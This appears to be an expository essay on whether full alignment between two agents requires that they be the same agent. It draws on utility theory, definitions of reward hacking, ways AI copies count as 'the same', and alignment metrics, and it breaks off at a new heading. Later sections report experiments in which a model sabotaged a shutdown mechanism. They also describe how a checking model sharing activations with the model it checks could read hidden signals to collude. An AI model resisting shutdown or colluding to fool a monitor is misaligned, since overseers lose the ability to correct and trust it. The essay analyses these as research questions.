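# Can two agents be fully aligned only if they are the same agent?

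## What the claim says

In decision theory, economics and research on AI safety, two agents are aligned to the extent that they want the same things. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to pursue goals. People and companies are agents, and *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) also counts AI systems, because their makers design them to pursue particular goals such as classifying images or driving a car. Most work on the subject deals with partial alignment, such as how closely an employee's aims match the employer's. A more radical claim is that two agents can be *fully* aligned only if they are the same agent. This implies that any two distinct agents differ in at least some of their interests.

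The claim has no canonical statement, but writers come close to it, usually while discussing something else. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) states, in a passage on conflicts between the people an AI assistant serves, that a single AI very likely cannot be maximally aligned with any two different humans, because any two humans have at least some conflicting desires or values. If the AI's preferences exactly matched both people's, the two people would have to share the same preferences. This version depends on what humans happen to be like and is hedged with "very likely", whereas the general claim covers all possible agents without a hedge.

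Strictly, "only if" means that full alignment requires identity, so any two fully aligned agents must be the same agent. A single pair of distinct but fully aligned agents would refute this. People tend to assume the converse as well, that identity guarantees full alignment, especially when the agents are copies of one program. Refuting the converse would require a case where "the same agent" has clashing interests. Neither idea implies the other.

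Several works discuss whether copies of one agent would be aligned with each other. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered software models of human brains and argued that copies with identical, stable motivations could solve problems of collective action even without laws to enforce their bargains. He did not think copying alone was enough. Copies might come to value different things as their experiences differed, and copies that cared about their own survival would try to escape deletion where others would accept it. A more recent essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*, makes the stronger claim that in a company staffed by copies of one AI, no employee would work towards anything other than the company's profits. That would remove one form of the principal-agent problem, in which an agent pursues something other than the interests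 of the person or body it acts for. But the author expects the problem to get worse between the AIs that run the company and its outside shareholders, who would know far less than the AIs do, and gives the whole picture only a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right. By contrast, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sketch a proof that a self-interested program and its accidental clone cannot perfectly control each other.

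### Preferences and the numbers that express them

Two agents are fully aligned, in the strict sense, when they rank all outcomes, and all gambles over outcomes, in the same order. An *outcome* is a way things could turn out. A *gamble* assigns probabilities to outcomes, such as an even chance of rain or sun. Two agents can rank outcomes in the same order and still rank gambles differently.

A *utility function* represents such a ranking with numbers. It gives each outcome a number so that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected number, which is the average of the outcomes' numbers weighted by their probabilities. Suppose three residents of a town care only about when a new bridge opens.

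| | Opens this year | Opens next year | Never opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Tom | 25 | 17 | 5 |
| Ruth | 10 | 4 | 0 |

All three want the bridge soon. The council offers a choice between a safe contractor, who will certainly finish next year, and a risky one, who has an even chance of finishing this year and will otherwise never finish. Ines values the safe contractor at 6 and the risky one at 5. Tom values them at 17 and 15, so he also chooses the safe one. Ruth values them at 4 and 5, so she chooses the risky one. Tom shares Ines's preferences, even though Ruth's numbers are much closer to Ines's than his are.

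The reason is that Tom's numbers are Ines's numbers doubled, plus five. A change of this kind is a *positive affine transformation*: it turns a utility function $u$ into

$$v(x) = a\,u(x) + b, \qquad a > 0.$$

The expected value of any gamble then changes in the same way, from $E[u]$ to $a\,E[u] + b$, so the gambles keep the same ranking. Ines and Tom would both switch to the risky contractor once its chance of success passed 60 per cent. Ruth would switch at 40 per cent, and doubling or shifting her numbers would not change that threshold. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) restates the converse, also a standard result: whenever two utility functions express the same preferences, some positive affine transformation turns the first into the second.

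So the sizes of the numbers don't show who cares more. Tom's 25 does not mean that he wants the bridge two and a half times as much as Ines does. Comparing their numbers that way would require a further scale of value that both accept. *Empathic Autonomous Agents* (2019) raises this point about settling conflicts between machines.

### What "fully aligned" can mean

Having the same preferences over everything is the strictest of three things people mean by full alignment. In Sourbut and colleagues' framework, two players are perfectly aligned exactly when their preferences are identical, and the framework's measure of collective alignment reaches its maximum only then.

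Full alignment could also mean making the same choice in every situation. In a fixed and fully described environment, this is nearly the same as having the same goals. *Aligned with Whom?* observes that in such an environment one can work out an agent's actions from its goals, except where two actions tie, and infer its goals from its actions. In other environments, agents with the same goals may choose differently. Ines and Tom may both want the best contractor but vote for different ones because Ines has heard that one of them is close to bankruptcy. Agents with different goals may also act alike for a while. Two drivers may both stop at every red light, one to spare pedestrians and the other to avoid a fine, until they reach a crossing without a camera. Goals are also hard to infer from behaviour because, according to a result in Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey, one can't determine which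 part of an agent's observed behaviour comes from its preferences and which from its way of planning, even with a preference for simple explanations.

The third and least demanding meaning is that the agents never conflict in the situations that actually arise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) makes a version of this precise for reward functions, the scoring rules that engineers use to train AI systems. Two reward functions are *unhackable* relative to a set of policies, which are rules for what to do in each state, if they never rank two policies in the set in opposite orders. One function may still score two policies equally when the other scores them differently.

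Their example is a cleaning robot. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. The robot gets one point each for the attic and the bedroom, but none for the kitchen. Given any two sets of clean rooms, the robot never prefers one while the owner prefers the other. But they can disagree about gambles. Suppose the choice is between a clean kitchen for certain and a 40 per cent chance of a clean attic, with nothing cleaned otherwise. The owner chooses the kitchen, which is worth 1 point to them, over the gamble, which is worth 0.4 on average. The robot chooses the gamble, which is also worth 0.4 to it, because the kitchen is worth 0.

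This is an instance of something general. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set contains every policy, randomised ones included, then two reward functions that never conflict must rank all policies identically, unless one of them is constant. For policies that may also depend on what has happened so far, the argument is short:

1. If the two functions never conflict and neither is constant, some policy is best by both and some policy is worst by both.
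2. Mixing the best policy with the worst, in varying proportions, gives a scale from bottom to top. Each function places any given policy somewhere on that scale.
3. Suppose the two functions place a policy at different points, say at 60 and 40 per cent. Then the 50 per cent mixture is worse than that policy by one function and better by the other, which is a conflict.
4. So both functions place every policy at the same point, and their rankings coincide.

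The result reverses for a finite list of policies. For any reward function, there is another that never conflicts with it, is not constant, and still ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added a small condition that this needs: the policies must not all fall on one line when plotted by how often each takes each action in each state. So "no conflict" requires the same preferences over a wide enough range of policies, but can require much less over a short list.

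The exception for constant functions also matters. An agent with such a function cares about nothing, so it never conflicts with anyone, even two owners who conflict with each other. Absence of conflict is therefore not transitive, unlike sameness of preferences.

Some definitions are looser still. *Empathic Autonomous Agents* defines a conflict of interests as a case where no combination of actions gives every agent its best result, so agents with no conflict may still disagree about every result except the best one. Brcic and Yampolskiy call a group aligned when each member gains at least as much from working together as it would if some of them acted in their own interest. A shopkeeper and a supplier who haggle over every invoice could be aligned in this sense.

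### What "the same agent" can mean

The phrase "the same agent" is just as ambiguous. In its narrowest sense, it means a single agent, as when a club's treasurer and its secretary are one woman. This sense makes the requirement most demanding, because no two separate agents could be fully aligned, however alike they were.

People often use "the same agent" more widely for software, to mean the same code or the same weights, which are the numbers a neural network acquires in training. Brcic and Yampolskiy borrow a philosopher's distinction for this, in which the code is a *type* and each running copy of it is a *token*. Two tokens of one type are the same agent in this wider sense but two agents in the narrow one.

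Finally, "the same agent" can mean an agent with the same preferences. Anyone who uses the phrase this way needs to explain what the claim adds, because full alignment in the strict sense already means having the same preferences.

Code and preferences are separate questions, and crossing them gives four cases.

| | Same preferences | Different preferences |
|---|---|---|
| **Same code** | Two copies of a route planner, each trying to minimise the total delay of all drivers in a city | Two copies of a trading program, each trying to enrich the account it manages |
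| **Different code** | Two route planners from rival companies, each trying to minimise that same total delay | A buyer's bargaining program and a seller's, built by different firms, one after a low price and the other after a high one |

If "same agent" means same code, the claim that full alignment requires identity implies that the lower left cell is empty. Its defender has to find an outcome that the two companies' planners rank differently. The claim that identity guarantees alignment implies that the upper right cell is empty, so its defender has to show that the trading programs are not a counterexample.

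### Four arguments for the claim

One argument starts from what distinguishes one agent from another. Physical boundaries do not seem to settle this, since a company outlives its staff and its buildings. *Aligned with Whom?* also allows that it may be useful to describe the same entity as an agent in some contexts and not in others. If physical boundaries do not distinguish agents, goals are a natural candidate. But then two bodies with exactly the same goals are one agent in two places, so two separate agents can never be fully aligned. The argument depends on whether goals alone distinguish agents, or whether memory, location and separate control over actions count as well.

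Another argument appeals to self-interest. It holds that every agent has some stake in itself, whether in its survival, its resources or its own reward. For any two agents, some outcome will then favour one at the other's expense, and they will rank it differently. Humans and animals plainly have such a stake, but showing that every possible agent has one takes further argument. A copy would also have a stake in itself, and *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) notes that identical agents can have distinct preferences when they phrase them with the word "my". So the premise supports the claim that full alignment requires being the same agent, but counts against the claim that being the same agent guarantees full alignment, at least where "the same agent" means the same code.

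A third difference is in information. Two agents are in different places and have different pasts, so they never know exactly the same things, and an agent's beliefs affect its choices as much as its desires do. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formalizes this by holding the reward fixed and varying only the model of how the world responds to actions. One model can then rank policy A above policy B while another ranks B above A. Economists also attribute much of the principal-agent problem to differences in information. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) cites a textbook result by Laffont and Martimort that if neither side had private information, the principal could write a contract that controlled the agent perfectly, even if their objectives conflicted. It remains open whether a difference in belief is a failure of alignment or only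 a reason why aligned agents sometimes act differently.

The last argument is that only a single decision-maker can be sure of acting in a coordinated way. Two friends who want to meet at a station, and do not care at which entrance, can still miss each other if neither has a phone. One person cannot fail in this way, so on this view the friends are less than fully aligned. Sourbut and colleagues distinguish alignment, which is about how similar the agents' preferences are, from capability, which is about how well the agents satisfy them. They class a traffic jam between self-driving cars that cannot plan and communicate well enough as a failure of capability, and would class the friends' missed meeting the same way. A defender of the argument has to reject that distinction or show that the friends wanted different things.

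## Deciding what counts as one agent

A bank might run a thousand copies of one AI model to answer its customers' questions. Asking whether the bank's agents are aligned could mean comparing one copy with another, or all the copies together with the bank. The two comparisons can give different results. So before comparing preferences, one has to say which two things the question is about and why they count as two.

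### If an agent is nothing but its preferences

The argument from individuation, which starts from what distinguishes one agent from another, depends entirely on this step. Written out, it is short:

1. Two agents are the same agent exactly when they have the same preferences.
2. Two agents are fully aligned exactly when they have the same preferences.
3. So two agents are fully aligned exactly when they are the same agent.

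Step 2 is just the definition of full alignment, so the argument stands or falls with step 1.

Something like step 1 is common in economics. Davis (2001), in *Agent Identity in Economics*, argued that standard theory tells economic agents apart by their sets of preferences. Davis (2014), in *Bounded Rationality and Bounded Individuality*, connected this with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that a utility function can represent any preferences that meet four consistency conditions. Standard theory treats the individual as nothing more than that function.

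If step 1 is right, "the same agent" means "agents with the same preferences", and the claim becomes "two agents have the same preferences only if they have the same preferences", which is trivially true. The two route planners from rival companies are then not a counterexample, because they count as one agent if they agree about everything. The converse, that identity guarantees alignment, is also trivially true.

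Davis also objected that step 1 itself is circular. In standard theory, two people can want the same things but neither can do the other's preferring, so what distinguishes Ines from Tom is that each has his or her *own* preferences. But to know that a preference is Ines's own, one must already have picked out Ines.

Davis was writing about economics, but his objection exposes an ambiguity in the argument. "The same preferences" in step 1 could mean preferences with the same content, in which case any two people who want exactly the same things are one agent, and the claim is empty. Or it could mean the very same preferences, held by the same bearer. Step 1 is then plausible, but step 3 no longer follows, because full alignment only requires the same content. If Ines and Tom ranked everything alike, and not just the opening dates of a bridge, they would still have two votes.

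Step 1 also leads to strange counts of agents. Davis's 2014 paper discusses prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice, in which people's preferences depend on a reference point, such as what they are used to having. A woman who has just lost £500 may accept a gamble that she would refuse a week later, once she has got used to the loss. If agents are their preferences, she has become a different agent by then. Davis describes such a person as fragmenting into multiple selves.

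Groups cause the opposite problem. Davis's 2001 paper uses the example of Gary Becker's economic model of the family, in which the husband's preferences stand in for everyone's. Those preferences alone aren't enough to determine whether husband and wife are aligned, because they would look the same whether the family really agreed or the husband was acting on his own wishes in its name.

### If an agent is something more

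Suppose instead that an agent consists of its preferences $P$ together with something else, $X$. Two agents are then the same only if both match:

$$(P_1, X_1) = (P_2, X_2).$$

Full alignment still requires only $P_1 = P_2$, so any two agents with the same preferences but a different $X$ are fully aligned without being the same agent. If $X$ is beliefs, two route planners with the same preferences are different agents when only one believes that a tunnel is blocked. If $X$ is abilities, they are different agents when only one can change the traffic lights. The same is true for memory if they have different records of last winter's traffic, and for body if they run on machines in different buildings.

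The converse still holds after all these additions. If preferences are part of what makes an agent, being the same agent guarantees having the same preferences. That guarantee is lost only if the definition leaves preferences out, as it does when "the same agent" means the same code.

There are good reasons to count agents by more than their preferences. Davis defined agency as the power to initiate events and bring them about, and the two planners have this power separately, since an engineer can switch one off and leave the other running. The law article *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) draws on a view it traces to John Locke, that mental states belong to the same thinker if they are disposed to interact with one another, in the way mental states characteristically do, and with no others. When one planner learns of the blocked tunnel, it changes its own routes, but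 the other's routes stay the same until someone passes on the news. So the planners are two thinkers, however similar their goals.

A defender of the claim can still use the argument from self-interest, but would need evidence about what agents want. We cannot get that evidence from the way we count agents.

### One person who becomes two

The word "letter" contains four letters if one counts types and six if one counts tokens, and which answer is better depends on what the count is for. The difference seldom matters when counting people, because no two people have the same mind, but philosophers have invented cases where it does.

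The best-known case of one person dividing into two is Derek Parfit's, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Surgeons divide Parfit's brain and transplant one half into each of his two brothers' bodies. Both of the people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. If only one half had survived, Parfit thought, the person who woke up would have been him. But the two survivors can't both be Parfit, because then they would be the same person as each other, and they are two people. Nor is there any reason to pick one over the other. Parfit concluded that he would be neither of them, but that this would be about as good as ordinary survival, since both would stand in the relation to him that matters.

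David Lewis disagreed. In *Survival and Identity* (1976), a response to Parfit's earlier work on such cases, he held that there had been two people all along, who shared a body and a mind until they separated. On that view, two people had exactly the same wishes for years. One could reply that they were a single agent during that time because they made every decision together. This reply shows that how many people there are and how many agents there are are separate questions.

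After the operation, on either view, there are two people who start with the same character and apparent memories. They are one type and two tokens. Whether they are fully aligned depends on whether their desires are about themselves, not on whether we count types or tokens. They agree if both want Parfit's book to be published, but their desires conflict if each wants to go home to Parfit's house and live there alone.

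Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah, has about 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from one root system. A logger would count thousands of trees, while a geneticist would count one organism. A cutting planted in another valley would share the grove's genes but not its roots, and a branch grafted on from a different aspen would share only its roots. Similarly, copies of an AI model may have the same weights but no connection with one another, and different models may work from one shared store of notes. The comparison helps only with counting, because trees have no preferences to align.

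### Boundaries that designers choose

The builders of an AI system decide many of these matters. In *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2019) used the term *identity design* for working out where one agent should end and another begin. His main example is self-driving cars from one manufacturer. The manufacturer may update the software in every car at once, perhaps using data that some of the cars recorded, which makes it awkward to treat each car as a separate agent. But an owner may well expect "my car" to put her safety first and keep her location private.

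Conitzer thinks designers should take such expectations seriously, because people may not adopt a technology that disappoints them. He cites a 2016 argument by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan that few people would buy a car that did not prioritize its occupants. Selling "selfish" cars could therefore save more lives overall, if it led more people to switch to a safer technology.

The boundaries between agents can also depend on the purpose for which we draw them. Conitzer points out that cars could make selfish decisions but share all their data, or make altruistic decisions but share little data. The selfish cars would have the same information but different goals, since each favours its own passengers. The altruistic cars would have different information, but they would share a goal if they all gave everyone's safety the same weight. So only the altruistic fleet could be fully aligned, even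 though the selfish fleet's pooled data makes it look more like one machine.

Designers also control an AI system's memory. Game theorists usually assume *perfect recall*, meaning that a player remembers everything it knew earlier in the game. Experimenters generally can't make human players forget a particular fact, and it might be wrong to try. But designers can make an AI system forget everything immediately, or share all its data about all its users among all its parts. Some poker programs are already designed to forget, which lets them handle larger games. Conitzer suggests that we may think of a system as several agents when two of its parts share no information, or when a part's memory is erased as it begins to represent a new user.

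A part that starts to represent a new user has probably changed its aims along with its memory, but two parts that share no information may still serve a single aim. If separate memories are enough to make them two agents, they are two agents with the same preferences, which contradicts the claim that two agents can be fully aligned only if they are the same agent.

### Seven ways for two AIs to be "the same"

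Companies often use one AI model to check another's work, and the checking may be worth little if the two collude. This makes it important to know whether they are "the same AI", but the phrase covers several things. Hebbar (2024), in *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"*, asks of any two actions whether they come from the same AI, and lists the senses the question can have:

- **Pretraining.** The models behind the two actions began with the same large initial training run, though later training may have changed them in different ways.
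- **Weights.** The models are identical in every parameter.
- **Context.** The model had the same text in front of it.
- **Activations.** Both actions depend on the same intermediate numbers, which the network computed as it read that text.
- **Memory.** Both processes could use one store of information, such as searchable notes.
- **Reward.** In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores, the actions earned the same score.
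- **Role in training.** The actions come from the same kind of task, such as writing code as opposed to criticising it.

Any of these can hold without some of the others. Most of the examples below are Hebbar's own.

| Arrangement | What the parties share | What they do not share |
|---|---|---|
| One model plays red, blue and green in a game, with a separate reward for each colour | Weights, context, activations | Reward |
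| Claude and GPT, models from different companies, take turns to write and receive one joint reward | Context, reward | Weights, activations |
| Two copies of GPT solve different parts of a maths problem and receive a reward only if the whole is right | Weights, reward | Context, activations |
| One model plays both debaters and the judge in a debate | Weights | Role in training, between judge and debaters |

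Which sense of "same agent" matters depends on the worry. Models with a shared training history might have similar misaligned goals, and their similar internal concepts might help them exchange hidden signals. Shared activations are a more direct channel for such signals. Suppose a model writes code and then, further down the same text, receives an instruction to check the code for security flaws. If its activations on the original request contained a signal that it was time to misbehave, the model can read that signal again during the check. Putting a new instruction at the top of the text for the checking step changes the activations on everything below it, so the two steps no longer share activations, even though they still use the same weights.

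Reward is the item on the list closest to preferences, though not very close. Red's actions earn red's reward, so training encourages them to work together but doesn't directly encourage them to help green. Yet Hebbar notes that unless the engineers separate the colours during training, most of the network's layers come under pressure to help all three players. A model's goals may also depend on more than reward. Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI agent's goals emerge from its training data, two kinds of reward-based training, the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the surroundings in which it works. Training shapes the weights, which all copies share, but the instructions, requests and surroundings can differ from copy to copy, so two copies can pursue different goals.

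### How the law might count AIs

Arbel and colleagues come closest to defending step 1 of the argument from individuation, for a practical reason. They imagine a user in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap models. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of these AIs had been using a defence contractor's network. Investigators have to work out which AI did it, but it isn't clear how many AIs there were.

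The article distinguishes two tasks. *Thin* identification connects each action to a human principal, who may be liable for it. *Thick* identification divides the AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that penalties can influence their behaviour. The article argues that the law will need both, because people often cannot foresee or monitor what their AI agents do.

They explain thick identification with a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If instead both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes or give Betty her property to keep it out of the courts' reach. On this view, the law should then treat the twins as a single agent and punish both for what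 either does.

This is a good reason to count agents by their goals when the purpose is deterrence, but a weaker reason to think the twins really are one agent. Punishing "both" assumes there are two women, either of whom could commit a crime without the other knowing. On the Lockean view the same article draws on, they are two thinkers, because what Anna learns doesn't affect what Betty does until Anna tells her. The twins with shared goals are better described as two aligned agents whom the law has reason to treat as one.

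Counting by goals is also hard to do. The article lists six obstacles:

- AIs work in swarms of copies.
- Models from different companies cooperate closely.
- An agent's parts can change one by one until nothing original remains.
- Some instances exist only for a moment.
- A copy may inherit the weights alone, or the instructions and the conversation as well.
- Nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its weights, and behaviour can mislead, since two instances may act alike for different ends.

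The proposed solution avoids the need to count agents. An *A-corp*, or algorithmic corporation, would be a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It would hold property, be liable for harm, and act only through a secure digital key. The AIs in charge would need the A-corp's money and computing power to pursue their own goals, so they would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Badly run A-corps would lose their resources to AIs with other aims and go out of business. Under this proposal, each surviving A-corp should over time come to behave like one agent with coherent goals.

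This is a prediction from incentives, and nobody has tested it on A-corps. For it to hold, AI managers must recognise which other AIs share their goals. That is one of the difficulties the proposal was meant to avoid, though under the proposal competition should weed out managers who get it wrong. Even if this works, an A-corp would not be fully aligned throughout. The proposal allows for lower-level AI "employees" that may not share the managers' goals, so the law could treat a group with several sets of preferences as one agent.

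### What an AI treats as itself

The law can choose its own units, but an AI's behaviour may depend on which unit the AI cares about. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with shutdown. If every instance of a model shares the same goals, ending one conversation does little to hinder those goals, because the other instances will keep pursuing them. If each instance has its own goal, ending the conversation may end the pursuit of that goal. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly to reduce the risk that they resist shutdown. Arbel and colleagues point out that this will not help if the AI cares about a unit other than its weights.

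The article cites 2025 experiments in which Palisade Research tested whether AI models would interfere with an attempt to shut them down. In the initial experiments, OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the researchers changed the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down". Models that had already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again after a shutdown.

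Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models care about their copies as they care about themselves. The evidence for that is thin, because the added sentence combined two claims, that there were no other copies and that the model would never run again. A model that cared only about its present instance might also resist more after reading that it would never run again. Separating the effects of the two claims would require telling some models that other copies will survive and others that they won't, while keeping the threat to the present instance the same. The experiment does show that a few words about what "you" are can change a model's behaviour while its weights stay the same.

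### Listing what the two candidates share

A practical way to start comparing two candidates is to name them exactly, for example "the copy serving this customer and the copy serving that one", and then note which of five things they share.

| Item | What sharing it shows about alignment |
|---|---|
| **Weights** | The two start with the same dispositions. They may still have different goals, because their instructions differ or because each is looking after itself, as in Brcic and Yampolskiy's argument about clones. |
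| **Context** | The two have the same information and instructions. Combined with the same weights, this is strong evidence of similar goals. Different contexts may contain different tasks. |
| **Memory** | The two can keep their beliefs and plans in step. This helps them to act together, but rivals can also read the same notes. |
| **Objective** | The two are fully aligned if the objective ranks every outcome and gamble, and if it means the same thing whichever of them holds it. A shared training reward is only evidence of a shared objective. |
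| **Principal** | The two answer to the same person or body, who may still give them conflicting tasks. Agents with different principals may also want the same things. |

Only a shared objective is enough by itself for full alignment. The other items matter because they give evidence about the objective or affect how well the two agents can pursue it.

The two copies of the trading program have the same weights but separate contexts, memories and principals. Both are instructed to "enrich the account you manage", but this refers to a different account for each copy, so they are not fully aligned. The two route planners have different weights, memories and principals, and only one of them may have information about the blocked tunnel. But "minimise the total delay of all drivers in the city" means the same thing for both. If that is their only objective and they measure delay in the same way,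 the planners are fully aligned.

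## Comparing the two agents' preferences

Once the two agents are identified, we can compare how they rank outcomes and gambles. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* describes alignment as the degree of overlap between two agents' rankings, but leaves open how to define "overlap" precisely. Sourbut and colleagues proposed a definition while studying *delegation games*, in which several principals each hand their decisions to an agent, and the agents' choices together determine what everyone gets. Passengers in self-driving cars on a shared road network are an example. The measures defined for these games can compare any utility functions over the same outcomes.

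### Putting two utility functions on one scale

Ines and Tom had the same preferences about the bridge but very different numbers, so comparing raw numbers is no use. Sourbut and colleagues first *normalise* each utility function, which takes two steps:

1. Subtract a central value, such as the function's average over all outcomes. This cancels any constant that someone has added.
2. Divide by the size of what is left. One measure of size is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squares. This cancels any positive multiplier.

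An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has nothing left after the first step, so its normalised utilities are all zero. For the three residents, with the outcomes in the order "this year, next year, never", the steps give:

| | Original numbers | After subtracting the average | After dividing by the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 10, 6, 0 | 4.67, 0.67, −5.33 | 0.66, 0.09, −0.75 |
| Tom | 25, 17, 5 | 9.33, 1.33, −10.67 | 0.66, 0.09, −0.75 |
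| Ruth | 10, 4, 0 | 5.33, −0.67, −4.67 | 0.75, −0.09, −0.66 |

Ines and Tom end up with identical numbers. This always happens when two agents have the same preferences, and never otherwise.

*Individual alignment* is then one minus half the distance between the two normalised functions:

$$IA = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \tilde u_1 - \tilde u_2 \rVert ,$$

where $\tilde u$ is a normalised utility function and the bars stand for the same measure of size as before. Two normalised functions are never more than 2 apart, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Ines and Tom score 1. Ines and Ruth score about 0.89. Ines would score 0 with someone who had exactly the opposite preferences and so wanted the bridge never to open.

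Sourbut and colleagues allow some other choices of central value and size, but not all. Suppose "size" meant the largest number in the list, ignoring signs. An agent with normalised utilities of −1, 0 and 1 would then score 0 with its exact opposite (1, 0, −1), but also with an agent at 1, 1, −1, which is not its opposite. The Euclidean norm avoids this. The score for Ines and Ruth would vary among the permitted choices, but Ines and Tom would always score 1, so a test for full alignment gives the same result whichever permitted choice is used.

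Scores between 0 and 1 are easy to misread. With the average and the Euclidean norm, the score depends only on the correlation between the two lists of utilities, and two agents with uncorrelated utilities score 0.29 rather than 0.5.

### Two cars and two routes

Sourbut and colleagues measure alignment within a group by comparing each agent with an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's overall welfare. Their main example has two self-driving cars, each of which can take the autobahn, for a payoff of 6, or the beachfront road, for a payoff of 2. If both cars choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or by 2 on the beachfront.

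| | Second car: autobahn | Second car: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **First car: autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car: beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

*Collective alignment* is one minus the agents' average distance from the imaginary agent, with more weight on agents whose utilities are larger:

$$CA = 1 - \sum_i \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}\,\lVert \mu - \tilde u_i \rVert .$$

Here $m_i$ is the size of agent $i$'s utilities after subtracting their average. The vector $\mu$ represents the imaginary agent and equals the sum of all the agents' utilities, after subtracting each agent's average, divided by the sum of the $m_i$.

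Both cars have an average payoff of 2.75 and a size of 4.33, so they are weighted equally. Each is about 0.65 away from the imaginary agent, which gives a collective alignment of about 0.35. This is only slightly better than the 0.29 they would score if their payoffs were unrelated. The worst outcome for both is when both take the beachfront, but each prefers to have the autobahn to itself.

This disagreement prevents both cars from getting their best result. The best average payoff they can achieve is 4, when they take different roads. The ideal average is 6, which would require both cars to have the autobahn to themselves at once. Sourbut and colleagues proved a limit on this gap. With the Euclidean norm, it can't exceed the agents' average size multiplied by one minus their collective alignment. For the cars, the limit is 4.33 × 0.65, or about 2.83, and the actual gap is 2. When collective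 alignment is 1, the limit is zero, so some outcome gives every agent its best possible result.

Multiplying an agent's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change its preferences, but it can change collective alignment unless the score is exactly 1. For example, multiplying the first car's payoffs by ten raises collective alignment from 0.35 to 0.78, because the first car's payoffs now dominate the group's overall welfare. A score below 1 therefore depends partly on a judgement about how much each agent counts.

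### Agents that differ in everything but preferences

Collective alignment is 1 if and only if all the agents have identical preferences. If their preferences are identical, so are their normalised functions. The imaginary agent then has the same function, so every agent's distance from it is zero. Conversely, if the score is 1, every agent is at distance zero from the imaginary agent, and therefore from every other agent.

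The converse requires that every agent care about something. An agent that is indifferent to everything has a size of zero, so it gets no weight in the average. Pairing it with any other agent would give a collective alignment of 1, even though the two don't have the same preferences. Individual alignment does not have this problem, because an indifferent agent scores 0.5 with any agent that cares about something.

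Nothing in this result requires the agents to be alike in other ways. Sourbut and colleagues also measure two kinds of capability:

- **Individual capability** is how well an agent responds to what the others do. It is 1 if the agent gets the most it could, given their choices, and 0 if it gets the least.
- **Collective capability** is how far the agents improve on what they would get by each pursuing its own interest. The starting point is the worst *equilibrium*, meaning a combination of choices in which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. A score of 1 means that the agents reach the best average payoff available.

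Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so in the only equilibrium both take the autobahn and each gets a payoff of 3. If they stay there, each has an individual capability of 1, but their collective capability is 0, because taking different roads would raise their average payoff to 4.

Sourbut and colleagues proved that all these measures are independent. With any three of the four fixed, the fourth can still take any value from 0 to 1 in some game. Alignment depends on the payoffs, and capability on how the agents play. *A General Language Assistant* makes a similar distinction in a footnote, noting that an agent whose only desire is for another's desires to be satisfied may still fail to satisfy them because it has a mistaken belief or can't carry out what it intends.

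Together, the two results can be used to construct counterexamples to the claim. Suppose one of the two route planners from rival companies nearly always finds the best route, while the other often misses it. Their individual capabilities are very different, but their collective alignment can still be 1. If an agent's identity depends partly on its abilities, the planners can therefore be fully aligned while being different agents.

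The independence proof uses freely chosen payoffs, so it shows only that such a pair is consistent with the definitions, not that any real pair exists. A coherent example is still enough to refute the claim, because the claim covers all possible agents. A defender would need an argument that something about agency rules the example out, such as the argument from self-interest.

### What else the principals need

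Full alignment between agents does not guarantee a good result for the people who use them. In the car example, the first passenger prefers the scenic beachfront, while the second passenger's preferences mostly match their car's. On the scale used for the bridge, the first passenger's alignment with their car is 0.24, and the second's is about 0.90.

It makes no difference to the cars which of them takes the beachfront, because the average payoff is 4 either way. But the passengers average 5 if the first car takes it and only 3 if the second does.

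Sourbut and colleagues' main theorem limits how far the principals can fall short of their best achievable average. The limit is the sum of three amounts:

- The first grows with each agent's misalignment with its own principal.
- The second is what the agents lose through individual mistakes and through failing to cooperate.
- The third reflects a mismatch in how much each party counts. Two assistants may be perfectly faithful to their employers and still strike a bargain that gives most of the benefit to the employer with less at stake.

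The mismatch disappears if the agents are fully aligned with one another, because they have nothing to trade off. The losses from mistakes and poor cooperation can remain, and they can be large. Sourbut and colleagues describe a game whose only equilibrium gives every player its ideal result, but in which players who fall slightly short of their best responses may end up with almost nothing.

They then checked the theory on randomly generated games. In one experiment, they raised one measure from 0 to 1 while holding the others at 0.9. At each step, they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes and recorded the principals' average welfare. Welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attributed to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. Low collective alignment limited the principals' welfare even when the other measures were nearly perfect.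 The pattern held in further runs with up to about 1,000 outcomes, though the theoretical limits became looser.

These experiments support the mathematics but provide little evidence about how often real agents are aligned. The payoffs were random numbers, and the researchers left out randomised strategies because no available method could find all the relevant ones in large games.

### One AI and two people

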